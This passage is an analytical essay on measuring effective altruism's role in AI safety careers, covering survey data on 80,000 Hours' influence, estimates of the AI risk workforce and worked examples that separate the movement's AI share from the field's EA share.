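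The opinions people report in surveys also depend on the question. When asked to divide the movement's resources, the same respondents gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes (including global catastrophic risks), and 24% to animals. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* found effective altruists lukewarm about longtermism, but a survey researcher warned in the comments against confusing people's views of longtermism with their views on how to allocate resources.

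### What respondents credit to 80,000 Hours

In both 2014 and 2015, about 20% of survey respondents said 80,000 Hours was important for getting them involved in effective altruism. That share rose to 50.7% in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 58.0% in *EA Survey 2022* and 59.2% in 2024. Without the people who reached the 2024 survey through 80,000 Hours, the 2024 figure would be 53.2%, still the highest of any source.

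People could tick as many sources as they liked, and those who ticked any chose 3.7 on average, so 80,000 Hours received about 16% of all the ticks. The 59% who ticked 80,000 Hours gave it some credit, but it didn't necessarily bring all of them into the movement.

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours also reports that 34% of respondents named at least one of its services among the things that had most improved their ability to have an impact in the previous 12 months. Only personal contact with other effective altruists ranked higher, at 42%. The 34% combines the website, podcast, job board and advising calls. Rethink Priorities' figures imply that about 11% named the job board and 5% the calls, the two services most directly related to getting a job.

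Neither question mentions AI or a change of job. A donor who found a better malaria charity through the podcast could truthfully tick 80,000 Hours in answer to both, and so could Priya, the hypothetical consultant who ended up at a malaria charity. Her brother, who found his AI safety job through a former colleague, might not tick it for either.

Less engaged respondents were also more likely than highly engaged ones to name 80,000 Hours as an influence on their impact (37% against 32%), though far fewer of them worked full time on an impactful cause. If the 34% mainly reflected moves into AI risk work, one would expect highly engaged respondents to name it more often.

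### Whether its recruits share its priorities

A staff member at Rethink Priorities used the 2022 survey to check whether people who had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours cared less about causes other than AI than respondents as a whole did. One might expect this because 80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016.

| Rating | First heard through 80,000 Hours | All respondents |
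|---|---|---|
| Global poverty, top (5 out of 5) | 28.6% | 28.7% |
| Global poverty, 4 out of 5 | 37.3% | 39.3% |
| Animal welfare, top | 9.6% | 11.8% |
| Animal welfare, 4 out of 5 | 26.0% | 30.1% |

The difference in top ratings for global poverty is a tenth of a percentage point. At about that time, 80,000 Hours published a ranking that placed global health outside the top group. Evidently, either its recruits did not adopt that part of the ranking, or enough people who already cared about poverty had joined through 80,000 Hours to offset the effect. Because 80,000 Hours recruits so many people, it was the second-largest source of respondents who gave global poverty the top rating.

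The gap for animal welfare is larger, and it is slightly understated because "all respondents" includes the recruits themselves, who made up roughly an eighth of the sample. Comparing the recruits with everyone else would widen the gap in top ratings from 2.2 points to about 2.5.

Time in the movement could have distorted the comparison. Respondents tend to favour causes that help people soon when they first join, then shift towards the long-term future. 80,000 Hours recruits are newer on average, which might raise their support for global poverty and hide an influence from 80,000 Hours in the other direction. But among the 1,059 people who joined in 2021 or later, 34.2% of 80,000 Hours recruits gave global poverty the top rating, still close to the 33.2% for everyone. The gap for animal welfare widened, with 8.9% of recruits giving it the top rating against 13.7% of everyone.

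These results are a strong reason not to infer the audience's priorities from the organisation's. AI was at the top of 80,000 Hours' list in 2022, but its recruits' views on poverty gave little support for assuming that most of them were bound for AI. However, people can give several causes a top rating, so the recruits may also have rated AI above average. They may also have taken AI jobs that suited them better, despite caring just as much about poverty. All of them joined before 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI, which may have changed whom it attracts.

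### Open Philanthropy's survey of people in longtermist work

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, surveyed about 200 people, most of whom did longtermist work or were interested in it. Such work includes reducing AI risk but also preventing engineered pandemics. Open Philanthropy mostly invited people its staff or advisers already knew, rather than anyone who considered themselves an effective altruist.

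Open Philanthropy's survey was far more thorough than the EA Survey, which takes about 20 minutes. Open Philanthropy expected its survey to take two hours, and later guessed that the typical respondent had spent three. The designers took advice from leaders of several organisations that the survey asked about, including 80,000 Hours. That probably made the questions clearer, but it also gave those organisations some say in how respondents would assess them.

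Respondents described in several ways what had been important on their path to longtermist work, and Open Philanthropy turned their answers into several measures. The credit 80,000 Hours gets can depend heavily on which measure is used. For example, someone might have been influenced by a friend, a book and an 80,000 Hours article. If they tick everything that mattered, all three get full credit, but if they divide 100 points among the three, the friend might get 70, the article 20 and the book 10. If 200 people all answered this way, 80,000 Hours would count as important to all of them on the first measure but get a fifth of the credit on the second.

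The survey is better evidence of how people reached this kind of work than the tick boxes of the EA Survey, because it asked each person three hours of questions. It can't show how often 80,000 Hours succeeds, because it left out nearly everyone who read 80,000 Hours' advice and went into other work. Suppose half of the 200 had credited 80,000 Hours. That would be an impressive result if 1,000 people had read its advice, but a modest one if 100,000 had.

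The sample is also a poor basis for estimating the whole AI workforce. Open Philanthropy included people who were merely interested in longtermist work, and its staff knew many of them through the movement. An AI safety researcher with no ties to effective altruism was much less likely to be invited.

### How many people work on AI risk

Estimates of the workforce range from "almost nobody" to several thousand:

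| Who counts | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People working directly on aligning superintelligent AI | "Almost nobody" (2026) |
| Researchers doing "direct alignment work", by a broader definition | A few hundred (2026) |
| Staff of technical AI safety organisations | 620 full-time equivalents (2025) |
| People working on alignment and control | Around 1,000 (80,000 Hours) |
| Staff of technical and non-technical AI safety organisations | About 1,100 full-time equivalents (2025) |
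| People working on any AI risk | Under 10,000 (80,000 Hours) |

The lowest estimate comes from the full title of *PSA*, a forum post by two people who work on AI safety but say they do not work on alignment. They had met someone who assumed that much of the safety community was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning how to make AI that is far more capable than people do what people intend. In their view, most of the community contributes only indirectly. A commenter disagreed about what counts as direct work, and included research on supervising AI systems, on how they generalise and on what happens inside them, because much of it should still be useful for more powerful systems. The two sides could therefore agree on what each researcher does and still reach very different totals.

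80,000 Hours adds that many AI risks other than alignment and control each have tens of people working on them. Its upper limit of 10,000 could include many people in policy, security and support, but the true number could be a fraction of that.

The 2025 counts came from a forum user who searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and then estimated the staff of each from its website. The list has 70 technical organisations, a few of them since closed, and 45 others that work on policy, advocacy and similar matters. Because it assigns each technical organisation to a category, it is possible to see how much the definition matters:

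| Technical AI safety staff, 2025 | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| All active organisations | 620 |
| Without groups that mainly test models, work on AI security or make forecasts | 494 |
| Also without the safety teams of AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta) | 404 |

Two defensible exclusions remove a third of the workforce. What is left is close to the commenter's "few hundred".

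Readers soon reported that the count was too low for some organisations and too high for others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said that the center had about 18 technical staff working on safety, not the 10 in the list. Someone at a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people thought that only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Another reader believed that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. Apart Research appears in the list twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

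The Berkeley researcher's main objection was that the list covers only people at AI safety organisations, not everyone working on AI safety. Many academics do relevant research without using the label, and the list omitted several Chinese groups. The researcher expected these omissions to outweigh any overcounting. The person who made the list agreed, and gave the example of a scientist who splits their time between ordinary AI research and new alignment methods, who would not appear on the list at all. This may be why 80,000 Hours arrives at 1,000 people for alignment and control alone, while the organisations' technical staff total only 620.

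The growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years also partly reflects better searching. The 2022 estimate included only 100 people in non-technical work. The 2025 list has 489, about 250 of them at organisations founded before 2022. Some of those organisations have certainly grown, but several were probably missing from the earlier estimate. The technical count doubled from about 300 to about 600, which is easier to believe because many new groups opened in those years.

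If the total did rise by 700, the net increase was about 230 people a year. The 80,000 Hours job board listed about 1,260 AI vacancies in 2024, or more than five for each person added. This is partly because the board includes AI jobs at companies and government bodies that the list only partly covers. Even so, counting each vacancy as a new member of the field would have overstated its growth several times over.

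### Following everyone who took a course

Unlike most of 80,000 Hours' programmes, training programmes have a complete list of the people they taught. A programme can look up everyone on the list a few years later and count the people who dropped out of the field as well as the successes. Voluntary reports of changed plans can't provide such a complete count.

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that 37% of the people who took BlueDot Impact's introductory AI safety courses in 2022 now work full time in the field. That is a high proportion for introductory courses, but the figure is second-hand, and how much movement into the field it shows depends on what the participants were doing beforehand.

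Suppose a hypothetical course has 100 participants and costs $10,000 per participant, or $1 million in total. Three years later, 37 of the participants work in AI safety. Ten of the 37 already did when they signed up, so 27 moved into the field. Twelve of those 27 would have moved anyway, so the course caused the other 15 to move.

| What the course counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
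| Everyone now in AI safety | 37 | $27,000 |
| People who entered the field after starting the course | 27 | $37,000 |
| People who entered because of the course | 15 | $67,000 |

The right number for measuring talent flow is 27, or fewer if some of these people are not effective altruists. A funder would want to know about the 15. Longterm Wiki puts the cost per career change at $5,000 to $40,000 for AI safety programmes, from lighter ones such as ARENA to more intensive ones such as MATS. These figures may differ partly because programmes count different rows of this table as career changes.

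The share is also uncertain when some people can't be traced. If the organisers could trace only 60 of the 100, and 22 of those worked in AI safety, they might report 37%. The true share could be anywhere from 22%, if none of the other 40 worked in AI safety, to 62%, if all of them did. Public career profiles can narrow that range, though they don't always show whether someone's job is about safety.

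Results from one programme also don't carry over to another. MATS participants have usually committed more time to the field than people on an introductory course, so a higher share of them could well hold AI safety jobs later even if MATS hadn't moved more people into the field.

80,000 Hours could do the same for its advising calls by looking up everyone its advisers spoke to in a given year. If it had asked them at the time whether they considered themselves effective altruists and whether they already worked on AI, it could count the effective altruists who had since moved into AI. It wouldn't need a comparison group, because the aim would be to measure the moves, not their causes.

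### Two shares that are easy to confuse

People sometimes cite the number of effective altruists in AI safety as evidence that the movement has turned to AI, or the movement's enthusiasm for AI as evidence that it dominates the field. These claims concern different shares. Let *B* be the number of people who are effective altruists and also do AI risk work, *E* the number of effective altruists and *W* the number of people who do AI risk work. Then

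$$\text{AI share of the movement} = \frac{B}{E} \qquad\qquad \text{EA share of the field} = \frac{B}{W}$$

Both have the same numerator, but they can move in opposite directions. In this invented example, the movement stays the same size while the field triples:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists (*E*) | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People in AI risk work (*W*) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
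| Effective altruists in AI risk work (*B*) | 600 | 900 |
| AI share of the movement (*B*/*E*) | 6% | 9% |
| EA share of the field (*B*/*W*) | 60% | 30% |

Another 300 effective altruists have gone into AI risk work, so the movement has turned further towards AI. But 1,700 people who aren't effective altruists have also joined, and effective altruists have gone from a majority of the field to a minority. Someone who surveyed only AI safety staff would see effective altruists' share halve and might conclude that they were leaving.

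Dividing one share by the other removes *B*, which is the hardest of the three numbers to find:

$$\frac{\text{AI share of the movement}}{\text{EA share of the field}} = \frac{W}{E}$$

This limits what the real shares can be, even though neither is known. If the field grew from 400 to 1,100 people between 2022 and 2025 while the movement stayed the same size, *W*/*E* rose by a factor of 2.75. If the AI share of the movement stayed constant, the EA share of the field must then have fallen by nearly two thirds. If the EA share of the field stayed constant, the AI share of the movement must have almost tripled. Most likely, the AI share rose and the EA share fell, each by less than that. Both changes could be much smaller if better searching explains half of the field's apparent growth.

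The EA Survey could measure the AI share of the movement if it again asked people to choose the one cause they work in. Measuring the EA share of the field requires a survey of AI risk workers, including those at AI companies and in government who have never been to an EA event. Both surveys would have to use the same definition of an effective altruist. Some AI safety researchers have read effective altruist books and share the ideas but would not call themselves effective altruists, so the definition could noticeably change both shares.
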